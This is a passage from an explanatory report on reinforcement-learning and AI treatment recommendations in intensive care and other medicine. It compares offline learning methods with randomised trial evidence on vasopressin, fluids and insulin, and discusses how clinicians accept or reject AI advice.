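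In one experiment, Laroche and colleagues repeatedly generated records of a simple program crossing a small grid and trained new policies on them. Unconstrained learning improved on the original program on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because some moves appeared only once or twice. The looser version of their method avoided this, and even the worst 1% of its policies did better, on average, than the original program. But when the original program was poor, the method was too restrictive to make the most of small datasets. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one and reports better average performance and better safety at a threshold of 10.

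A count is also less informative when the patient state it refers to includes dissimilar patients. Six examples supported the AI Clinician's advice to give more fluid to the patient recovering from heart surgery, enough to pass a threshold of five. But if those examples came from a mixed group, none of them may have involved a patient like this one.

### Penalising unusual treatments

Conservative Q-learning has no cutoff. The policy can choose any treatment, but the method lowers the estimated value of treatments that the policy uses more than clinicians did. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the error that the algorithm tries to minimise when it fits *Q* to the records:

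α × (average *Q* of the policy's choices − average *Q* of the clinicians' choices).

The algorithm can reduce this penalty by lowering its estimates for treatments that the policy favours and raising them for treatments that clinicians favoured. It still has to fit the recorded outcomes, which keeps its estimates for common treatments close to the data. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the penalty therefore falls mainly on treatments with little data, which may be overestimated. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

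For a single decision, a policy that always gives a treatment clinicians chose with probability *p* loses α(1/*p* − 1) from its estimated value. In the earlier example of 100 patients, survival was 70% among the 20 given norepinephrine and 60% among the 80 given fluid. With α set to one percentage point, the estimates become 66% for norepinephrine and 59.75% for fluid, so the policy still chooses norepinephrine. With α set to three points, they become 58% and 59.25%, so the policy chooses fluid, as most clinicians did. A treatment that clinicians chose 1% of the time would lose 99 points even with α set to one point.

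The penalty depends on the share of patients who received a treatment, not directly on their number. A treatment given to 1 patient out of 100 gets the same penalty as one given to 1,000 out of 100,000, although the second group provides far better evidence. Kumar and colleagues show that if the penalty's weight, α, is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. With more records, a smaller α is enough. In their tests, the method often scored two to five times higher than earlier offline methods, but on simulated control tasks, not medical ones.

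Medical results are less impressive. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested a version with extra protection against overestimates on simulated sepsis patients. When it learned a single policy for all patients, their average organ failure score was 7.06, compared with 9.34 for ordinary deep Q-learning (lower is better). The policy that had generated the training data scored 5.16, and neither method beat it, even when trained separately for each patient. That policy had learned by trial and error in each patient's own simulator, so it was probably harder to beat than clinicians would be. The comparison used only 10 test patients.

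The penalty does not ensure that anyone can test the resulting policy. When Matsson and colleagues applied conservative Q-learning to sepsis, the effective sample size for evaluating the policy was 6.5 out of 2,297 patients. The policy's estimated value was 67.3, below the clinicians' 71.6, but with so small an effective sample, the estimate could easily be too high or too low.

### Offering several treatments

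Two doses may give a patient much the same chance of survival but have different side effects. A policy that must name one best dose hides this. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a method that lists every treatment whose expected result is close to the best, and lets the doctor or patient choose. A treatment is on the list if

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≥ (1 − ζ) *V*\*(*s*),

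where *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best possible care from that state and ζ is now the margin the designers will accept. If the best treatment offers 80% survival and the margin is 5%, the list includes anything that offers at least 76%. For a patient whose best chance is 20%, the cutoff is 19%, so the permitted loss gets smaller as the prognosis gets worse.

A clinician who picks an option 5% below the best at each of two decisions could end up almost 10% below the best overall. The method therefore calculates *Q* as if the clinician will pick the worst treatment on the list at every later step, and keeps a treatment only if the total loss stays within the margin.

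A list can also help when doctors have information that the records lack. In the earlier example, only the doctors knew which patients had fluid in their lungs, and the records showed 75% survival with norepinephrine and 80% with intravenous fluid. A 10% margin would put both treatments on the list, so doctors could keep choosing based on whether a patient had fluid in the lungs, and mortality would stay at 22.5%. A 5% margin would leave only intravenous fluid, and mortality would rise to 30% if doctors followed the advice.

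Tang and colleagues tried the method on 20,940 patients with sepsis, considering only treatments that appeared at least five times in a state. With a 5% margin, half of the 750 states had more than one option. The options were usually similar doses, and healthier patients had more of them. But the method also rated the highest doses of fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients who receive such doses may be so ill that the choice makes little difference. The result could also come from the error described in the previous section, in which a few unusual patients make minimal treatment look good for the sickest. A doctor would need to know which explanation was right before considering the highest doses and no treatment interchangeable.

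The estimated values are also hard to believe. One estimator gave 91.6 for the single best policy and 84.3 for the lists, compared with 73.1 for clinicians. The first figure implies that about 4% of patients would die, whereas about 14% actually did. The researchers mainly aimed to find reasonable alternatives, not to establish the best treatment for sepsis.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports a benefit outside medicine from a similar approach that uses an AI agent's estimates to shorten the list of actions a person chooses from at each step.

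### Children on ECMO

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) keeps patients alive when their lungs or heart fail. A pump draws blood out of the body, passes it through a device that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, and returns it. Staff have to keep adjusting the machine, and brain injury is one of the main dangers. ECMO is rarely used in children (an international registry recorded 2,394 uses in 2021), so a learning system has few examples.

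*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) used records from 78 children, averaging 80 hours each. Every hour, the policy decides whether to raise, lower or leave alone each of four settings: the blood flow, the oxygen flow, and the oxygen concentrations in the ECMO machine and the ventilator. The reward increases when measurements such as blood pressure and blood oxygen move towards target ranges, and falls when a brain injury appears or gets worse.

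The researchers sorted the hourly states into 100 groups and applied baseline bootstrapping. If clinicians had made a change fewer than 5, 10 or 15 times in a group, the policy had to copy how often they made it. They compared this method with unconstrained learning and an imitation model, and estimated values by fitted Q-evaluation. Disagreement is the share of hourly decisions in which the policy's most likely choice differed from the clinician's.

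| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 0.68 |
| Constrained, threshold 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 |
| Constrained, threshold 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 |
| Constrained, threshold 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 0.06 |

Training used roughly 4,000 hours of data at a time, or about 40 per group. A threshold of 5 therefore allows a change only if clinicians made it in at least about one hour out of eight, and a threshold of 15 requires more than one out of three. Clinicians usually left the settings alone, so a higher threshold rules out most changes and the policy goes back to copying what clinicians did.

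Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues favour the threshold of 5, which scored highest on a measure that combines estimated value with agreement (0.65, against 0.63 for the other two thresholds). That measure penalises every disagreement, including any that would have helped a child. The estimated values are least reliable where disagreement is greatest, so much of the unconstrained policy's apparent advantage could be error. The study gives no estimated value for the clinicians themselves, so it shows only that the constrained policy scored better than a model imitating them.

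The researchers counted examples for each setting separately, so the constraint does not stop the policy from recommending four changes that were each fairly common but that no clinician had ever made together. They caution that unrecorded differences between patients may have biased the results, and say the system needs testing at other hospitals and in prospective studies before any clinical use.

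### Daily decisions about diuretics

Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove more salt and water, which can relieve breathlessness when fluid has built up in the lungs. Doctors vary in when they start and stop them. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, an academic medical centre. All the patients were adults who had come through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen within a day.

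The policy decided each day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic. Lee and colleagues trained it on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived. One constraint stopped it from choosing actions that clinicians were unlikely to take, and another penalised choices whose results were uncertain.

The largest effect came from a further step, which had the policy defer to the clinician in states where neither choice seemed to make much difference to survival. Of the 60 states, the policy deferred in 36 and recommended the majority's choice in 22. It went against the majority in the other two, where it always recommended the drug and clinicians gave it about a third of the time. Without this step, no version of the policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, so the researchers could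 not reliably evaluate any of them.

The final policy disagreed with the average clinician on 21.2% of decisions, slightly less often than clinicians disagreed with each other (22.9%). It had an effective sample size of 3,168, nearly half the test set. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so the policy might have no benefit.

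The estimate was larger for the 2,152 stays that included one of the two states in which the policy went against the majority. Estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction of 1.6 points (0.4 to 2.8). This is the study's most interesting result, because it concerns a specific departure that a trial could test, but it is also the one where confounding is most plausible. Patients in those states tended to have signs of both excess fluid and mild kidney impairment, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the kidney problems made doctors hesitate to give the drug. If doctors gave it mainly to patients who seemed strong enough to tolerate it, those patients might have survived more often anyway. Patients could also enter these states partway through their stay, so earlier treatment may have affected who was in the subgroup.

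### Confounding and shared errors

These constraints guard against treatments with too few examples, but confounding can occur even when examples are plentiful. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, treatment B looked better than A only because clinicians gave it mostly to the mildly ill. Each treatment had 500 examples, so baseline bootstrapping with a threshold of 100 would let the policy give everyone B. Conservative Q-learning would subtract the same amount from both treatments' estimated values, leaving B ahead, and a list with a 5% margin would exclude A.

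*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) adds a separate penalty for treatments whose apparent effects could be due to something unrecorded. The method was tested in a sepsis simulator where the records omitted diabetes. This omission distorted the apparent effect of vasopressors but not of the other treatments, and the method's measure of uncertainty was correctly highest for vasopressors. Researchers still have to choose the penalty's weight. If it is too low, the policy is close to ordinary offline learning, and if it is too high, the policy avoids treatments that would have helped.

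Constraints can also preserve mistakes that clinicians share. Suppose that 98 of 100 doctors give too much fluid to patients in a certain state. The two who give less provide too few examples to pass a count threshold, and conservative Q-learning would subtract 49α from the estimated value of a policy that always followed them. The constraint becomes stronger as the error becomes more common. If it were relaxed, the policy's advice would depend on the few patients those two doctors treated. To find out whether less fluid is better, doctors would have to give less to many more patients and compare the results.

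## What randomised trials have shown

A randomised trial removes confounding because chance, not a doctor's view of the patient, decides who gets which treatment. Few learned policies have been tested in one. Large trials have instead compared the treatments that some of these policies favour, such as earlier vasopressin or less fluid. This evidence is indirect but useful, because if a policy is supposed to save lives by moving patients towards a treatment, a trial that does the same should save at least some of those lives.

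### The OVISS rule for vasopressin

Doctors disagree about how long to wait before adding vasopressin to norepinephrine. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), used reinforcement learning to look for the best time. Their problem was narrower than the AI Clinician's because every patient was already receiving norepinephrine and the system chose each hour only whether to start vasopressin.

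The training data covered 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, each followed for up to 120 hours after shock began. The patient state combined fixed facts such as age and existing illness with 14 features updated every hour, including vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The reward combined survival to hospital discharge with changes in blood pressure, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen.

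The full study included 14,453 patients. Besides the training group, there were 628 patients from the same California hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals. In the outside hospitals, the rule differed sharply from what clinicians had done:

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
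| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median organ failure score at the start | 9 | 7 |

The medians in the two columns describe different groups, the 3,186 patients who received vasopressin and the 8,884 who would have received it under the rule, so the one-hour gap in timing understates the disagreement. At least 5,698 patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin never received it. Even among 2,362 patients for whom the rule and the clinicians both chose it, the hour matched only 14% of the time.

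Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Because the reward includes more than survival, this gain cannot be converted into lives saved. In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

The second analysis, on the 10,217 outside patients, compared hours in which care matched the rule with hours in which it did not, after weighting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is a better comparison than the AI Clinician's U-shaped graphs because it adjusts for how sick patients were as their condition changed. But it can adjust only for what was recorded, and Kalimouttou and colleagues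 acknowledge that the model had no data on the source of the infection or on when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess.

The direction of any remaining bias is hard to guess. Doctors tend to give vasopressin to their sickest patients, which would make care that matches the rule look worse than it is. But a doctor may also withhold a second vasopressor from someone who does not want treatment escalated. That patient's care departs from the rule and the patient will probably die, which makes matching care look better. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may also be a sign of a vigilant team whose patients do well for other reasons.

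They calculated an E-value of 1.46, so a fairly weak hidden factor could account for the whole association. By the same method, a hidden factor with a strength of about 1.27 would be enough to bring the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.

They also ran two checks in which a sound analysis should find no association, and neither showed a significant one. The first tested whether matching the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered blocks of time. This is a weak test of the main worry, because severely ill patients are more likely to die in both kinds of block. The second replaced the rule with an arbitrary one, starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Care that matched this rule had an odds ratio for death of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30).

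The result also depended on choices that have little to do with medicine. The association with mortality was no longer significant when the researchers grouped the records into two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. Each change produces a slightly different rule, so these results do not prove that the original was wrong, but a doctor has no clinical reason to think that the one-hour version is the right one.

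Lowering the discount factor from its original 0.99 per hour to 0.95 had a similar effect. A death five days away then counted for about 0.2% as much as an immediate one, down from about 30%, so the system learned almost entirely from short-term changes. The odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11), although the weighted importance sampling estimates stayed much the same. A policy can apparently keep its advantage in reward while its association with survival weakens.

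The reward may help explain why the rule recommended vasopressin for so many patients. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, and the reward gave credit for both. A system trained this way could learn to recommend the drug even if it has no effect on survival. The AI Clinician's reward was based only on survival, so it gave no credit for these other effects.

### The VASSPR trial

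Results from a randomised trial on nearly the same question appeared in October 2026. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two recommendations, starting with one chosen at random for each hospital. One recommendation was to add vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other was to wait until the dose reached 0.4.

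The hospitals built the current threshold into their electronic order forms, and a nurse started vasopressin when the patient reached it. Doctors who ordered another vasopressor without vasopressin could get a pop-up reminder, but they remained free to start vasopressin at a different dose or not at all. Patients were analysed in the group their hospital belonged to when they first received a vasopressor, regardless of what their doctors then did. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, because doctors could not move sicker patients from one group to the other.

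The trial included 3,959 patients. HealthDay (2026) reports that 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, not a significant difference. The recommendations did change practice. Among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. The median peak dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was started was 0.14 under the lower threshold and 0.34 under the higher one.

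According to Europa Press, cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, was slightly more common with the earlier start, but this made no meaningful difference to patients' outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive drug the patient may not need.

A difference of 1.2 percentage points does not rule out a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.1-point reduction in mortality with the lower threshold to a 1.7-point increase. This assumes that the mortality figures cover all 3,959 patients, as the planned main analysis did, and that the groups were about equal in size. It ignores the grouping of patients by hospital and any adjustment for their characteristics. Peltan and colleagues had originally planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80%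 chance of detecting a fall from 33.0% to 27.6%, and ended up with nearly twice that number.

The OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 would lower a mortality of 33.0% to 28.5%, a fall of 4.5 points, which is just outside the rough interval. But the two figures measure different things, because OVISS compared care that followed a rule with care that did not, while VASSPR compared hospitals' recommendations, and many patients would have had similar care under either.

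Suppose vasopressin lowers mortality by five percentage points in patients who would otherwise go without it. In the group most likely to be affected, the lower threshold led 25 more patients in every 100 to receive the drug. Mortality in this group as a whole would then fall by about 1.3 points, and by less across the whole trial. The trial could easily miss an effect of this size, although patients who would receive vasopressin under either threshold might also gain from starting earlier.

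The diluted comparison is the relevant one for a hospital choosing a guideline, because its doctors would also sometimes deviate from the guideline. The comparison is less informative about the drug's effect on the patients who get it.

### What VASSPR implies for the OVISS rule

VASSPR tested the general change OVISS would make to practice, which is to start vasopressin sooner and more often. Its higher-threshold group was treated similarly to patients in the OVISS records, whose clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37. Its lower-threshold group started even earlier than the OVISS rule's median of 0.20. If this change saved many lives in septic shock generally, VASSPR should have shown a clearer advantage.

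The trial did not test the rule itself. OVISS recommends starting at different doses for different patients, depending mostly on how long they have been in shock, their organ failure score, their norepinephrine dose and their lactate. The middle half of its recommended starts ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, which spans both of the trial's thresholds. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Mortality with early start | Mortality with late start |
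|---|---|---|
| First half of patients | 31% | 35% |
| Second half of patients | 35% | 31% |

In a trial of fixed thresholds, mortality would be 33% in both groups, but a rule that could distinguish between the two kinds of patient would reduce it to 31%.

The example favours OVISS by assuming that early vasopressin harms some patients. OVISS recommends the drug for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%, so it mostly adds treatment. It can also change the timing, but a large part of any benefit would have to come from giving more patients vasopressin. VASSPR increased vasopressin use considerably, with little, if any, improvement in outcomes. This is therefore stronger evidence against OVISS than against a policy that gave vasopressin to some new patients and withheld it from as many who would otherwise have received it.

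Kalimouttou and colleagues could reply that their own data had already suggested that fixed rules fail. Care that matched an arbitrary rule of starting vasopressin after two hours had no significant association with survival. They also tried three simple triggers (a lactate above 4 millimoles per litre, a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, and low blood pressure at least 12 hours into shock), and patients whose care matched these did worse than under the clinicians' own choices. On this view, the benefit comes from picking the right moment for each patient. This is coherent, and VASSPR does not refute it, but it gives up the simplest explanation for the OVISS result, that patients in septic shock lack vasopressin and do better when they receive it early.

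An older trial, VASST, which gave patients either vasopressin or norepinephrine, lent that explanation some support. According to Critical Care Reviews, 28-day mortality was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in patients with less severe shock, 90-day mortality was 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% with norepinephrine. "Less severe" meant a norepinephrine dose below 15 micrograms per minute, or about 0.21 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a 70 kg person, which is close to the OVISS rule's median starting dose.

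Kalimouttou et al. and Peltan et al. both cited this subgroup as a reason to think that earlier vasopressin might help. But the effect did not differ significantly between milder and more severe shock (p = 0.10), and VASSPR, a much larger trial, did not confirm that starting earlier saves lives. The subgroup and the OVISS records may both have been misleading, even though they seemed to be independent signs of the same benefit.

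Another observational study shows how easily following a rule can be associated with better survival. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol set the threshold at 0.25. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment for organ failure and other differences, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when care departed from the protocol (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.85).

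Taken literally, this would make the choice of threshold one of the most important decisions in intensive care, which is hard to reconcile with VASSPR. The association more likely reflects how patients came to match the protocol, since someone who recovers quickly on a low dose of norepinephrine and never gets vasopressin has followed it automatically. De Nadal warns that confounding and the timing of treatment could have produced the association. The same warning applies to OVISS, although its hour-by-hour weighting handles timing better.

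The two studies also differ in their kidney results. In OVISS, patients whose treatment matched the rule had less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). In VASSPR, the median number of days without kidney replacement therapy was the same under both thresholds. This is weaker evidence against OVISS than it seems, because most patients in septic shock never need dialysis. The median would hardly change even if earlier vasopressin spared a fair number of the minority who do.

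A direct test of OVISS would randomise patients or hospitals to follow the rule or not, as Kalimouttou and colleagues recommend before anyone uses it at the bedside. VASSPR's records could provide a cheaper first test, and Peltan and colleagues planned to share anonymised data with other researchers. Researchers could apply the rule to each patient's condition at enrolment and divide patients into those it would start immediately and those it would have wait. Because the threshold was assigned at random, comparing the two thresholds within each group would be free of confounding. If the rule identifies the right patients, the lower threshold should help the first group more than the second. The differences might still be too small to detect, but a clear result in the opposite direction would save the expense of a new trial.

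### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more frequent vasopressors than doctors gave. At least two large trials have tested that shift as a general strategy. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,000 patients at 51 sites in three countries and analysed 963 of them. All had come to an emergency department in septic shock, with blood pressure that was or had been low despite at least a litre of fluid.

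In one group, doctors stopped using fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor straight away, giving small extra amounts of fluid if the patient seemed to need them. In the other, they gave as much as another litre of fluid within an hour, continued with half-litre doses as needed, and added a vasopressor if fluid was not enough. Staff followed the assigned approach for 6 to 24 hours. The main outcome was how many of the next 90 days a patient spent alive and out of hospital, counted as zero for anyone who died.

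| | Early vasopressors | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital | 76 | 76 |
| Died within 90 days | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs, reported as an adverse event | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in days alive and out of hospital ran from −2.7 to 2.7. Mortality was slightly higher with early vasopressors, but this could be due to chance, since the relative risk of 1.14 had an interval from 0.85 to 1.54. Restricting fluid seemed to protect the lungs, but Peake and colleagues caution that staff knew which treatment patients were getting and may have been more likely to report lung problems in the group that received more fluid.

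CLOVERS, a larger trial from 2023, stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Restricting fluid for 24 hours did not reduce deaths before hospital discharge, and Peake and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with this result. Morgenstern's appraisal of the newer trial, *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026), adds that a third fluid trial, CLASSIC, had a similar result. Patients in CLOVERS and CLASSIC had already received more fluid when they joined, so the ARISE FLUIDS trial fills a gap by testing the choice earlier.

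These trials make it even less plausible that the AI Clinician's general shift in treatment would produce its estimated benefit. Converted into mortality, that estimate implied that the policy would prevent at least half of deaths. In ARISE FLUIDS, doctors gave one group about half as much fluid as the other and used vasopressors in many more of its patients. The trial's confidence interval is compatible with at most a 15% relative reduction in mortality, from 14.4% to about 12.2%.

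As with OVISS, the remaining claim is that the policy can tell which patients need which treatment. Peake and colleagues looked for differences in treatment effect by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection and fluid already received, and found no meaningful ones. The largest contrast was by severity. With early vasopressors, less severely ill patients spent 2.6 more days alive and out of hospital (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 6.3), and more severely ill patients spent 1.1 fewer (−5.1 to 1.9). A policy that combines many features might find a pattern that no single feature shows, but these results don't suggest that such a pattern is strong.

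The trial also excluded many of the patients for whom doctors thought the answer was clear. Morgenstern notes that the main reasons were an obvious need for fluid, or heart or kidney failure that made fluid dangerous. Among the patients who remained, doctors had no firm view, and on average the choice made little difference. A learned policy could improve on current care in this group only by finding differences that the doctors could not see. It could also do harm outside the group by overriding doctors' correct judgements.

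The patient in the opening case had received slightly more than the trial's limit of two litres. If the results apply to her, neither the doctor's plan nor the on-screen recommendation is generally better for survival. The signs of fluid in her lungs would be a better reason to follow the recommendation than any average effect of vasopressors.

### Insulin systems tested on patients

Unlike the sepsis policies, two insulin-dosing systems described earlier have guided the treatment of real patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues built one of them, RL-DITR, with reinforcement learning. It first used hospital records to learn a model of how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, then learned to choose doses by testing them on that model. Its doses were closer to an expert panel's than those of junior and intermediate physicians, but its test on 16 patients had no control group.

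In Ying and colleagues' randomised trial, physicians kept control of the dose but accepted nearly all of the system's recommendations. The trial lasted five days on the wards of three medical centres and measured the share of time each patient's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

The trial by Ying and colleagues was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the system was not worse than the specialists by more than six percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower limit of the confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 points, well within that margin. Adverse events did not differ significantly.

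The system's observed advantage of 2.7 points amounts to about 39 minutes a day. A trial would need roughly 1,200 patients, eight times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small. Glucose is also an intermediate measure, and five days of readings cannot show whether patients would have fewer complications, such as eye and kidney damage, which take years to develop.

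The low override rate could mean that the physicians accepted many doses they would not have chosen, in which case the trial is evidence about how well the system does when it departs from their judgement. It could also mean that the system mostly recommended what they would have given anyway, in which case the trial shows that a program can reproduce good specialist care. That would be valuable in a hospital without an endocrinologist, but it would be little help in deciding whether to follow the system when a specialist disagrees. Distinguishing the two explanations would have required the physicians to write down their own dose before seeing the recommendation.

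Insulin dosing is also an easier problem than treating septic shock. Glucose responds within hours, staff measure it several times a day, and doctors broadly agree on the target. Staff can usually spot a bad dose in time to correct the next one. In septic shock, the outcome that matters is a single event days or weeks later, and most patients survive or die for reasons unrelated to any one dose. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 31% would need about 17,000 patients, more than four times as many as VASSPR. Success with insulin therefore suggests that learned policies can work where feedback is quick, but gives little reason to trust one in septic shock.

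### Language models and graded cases

Researchers have also compared language models with physicians on written cases about what to do next for a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomised 92 physicians to answer five such cases with or without GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and revealed information in stages, and graders marked the answers against a guide written by experts. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The model alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

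This trial randomised physicians, not patients, and no patient received the recommended care. Its result fits the second meaning of "outperform", higher marks from experts. It shows that the model can help physicians give answers that other experts approve of, including considerations that a busy doctor might leave out. That could well improve care where experts are right and ordinary practice falls short of their advice.

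Written cases leave out much of what makes treatment decisions difficult. Someone has already chosen which facts to include, so neither the physician nor the model has to detect that a patient looks worse than the measurements indicate. No unexpected response to treatment forces a change of plan, and no nurse or colleague objects to the plan.

The marking guide can also be wrong. Before VASSPR, experts persuaded by OVISS and the VASST subgroup might reasonably have given marks for starting vasopressin while the norepinephrine dose was still low. A model that recommended this would then have outscored a doctor who preferred to wait. In VASSPR, patients whose hospitals recommended waiting did about as well as those whose hospitals recommended starting early.

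## How clinicians respond to advice they would not have given

Advice that differs from a clinician's own plan changes the patient's treatment only if the clinician accepts it. The clinician can err by following advice that is worse than their plan or by rejecting advice that is better. One cause of following worse advice is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence, or to disregard that evidence. Rejecting better advice causes no new harm, but it wastes whatever advantage the learned policy has.

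Researchers can count either error only if they know which choice was right, and this is easier to establish for diagnosis than for treatment. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the system in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379 of those 395. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33.

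In those 33 cases the system must have been wrong, while in the other 71 it could have been right or wrong. The clinicians therefore accepted at least 84% of the correct advice they had disagreed with (379 of at most 450) and at most 33% of the wrong advice (16 of at least 49). They distinguished correct advice from wrong advice fairly well, probably because they could look at the image again with the system's suggestion in mind. Professors of otology accepted advice less often than trainees, but when they rejected it they were right in only 11 of 26 cases.

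For treatment, researchers can use experts' preferences as the right answer. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in short vignettes. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), fair (0.5) or the best (1). The researchers made up the recommendations, with one poor choice for every two best ones.

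Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. Only the drop with bad advice was statistically significant, but clinicians lost more by not following good advice. They would have scored 1 if they had always followed it, so they lost 0.616 on average. Bad advice lowered their average score by 0.058 compared with no advice. Good advice was also twice as common, so the total loss from not following it was about 20 times the total loss from bad advice.

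That ratio depends on the artificial design, in which good advice was always the specialists' top choice. The clinicians also could not learn how reliable the advice was, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model. Prior views seem to have mattered, since clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% of those who said they were extremely familiar.

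### Stopping dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues used a simulated intensive care unit to test whether physicians could catch a dangerous recommendation. Each of the 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. They believed the recommendations came from a system that had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively. In fact, the researchers had written all the recommendations. Each physician received four safe and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe.

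The physicians said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones if the doses were about to reach the patient automatically. They caught 92% of the unsafe ones if we also count cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. Junior physicians asked for another opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%, so much of this extra protection depends on a colleague being available.

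Other staff can also pressure physicians. Each physician had one unsafe case in which the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change their decision. This persuaded two of the 38, both junior, to let an unsafe dose go ahead.

The 83% is probably higher than it would be for a real system's mistakes. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure, and acknowledge that this could exaggerate how often physicians would intervene. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which may have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be of a system that was nearly always sensible. The physicians were also under no time pressure.

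The 29% is harder to interpret, because "safe" meant that specialists found the dose credible, not that it was better than the physician's own. Some of the 44 stopped recommendations may have been worse than the physician's plan. The experiment therefore measured how well physicians recognise dangerous advice, but not whether they recognise advice that is better than their own plan.

### Measuring influence

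A doctor can reject a recommendation and still be swayed by it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a standard formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

Suppose a doctor plans 200 millilitres of fluid an hour, the system recommends 100, and the doctor settles on 150. The influence is (150 − 200) / (100 − 200), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had kept to 200 and 1 if the doctor had switched to 100.

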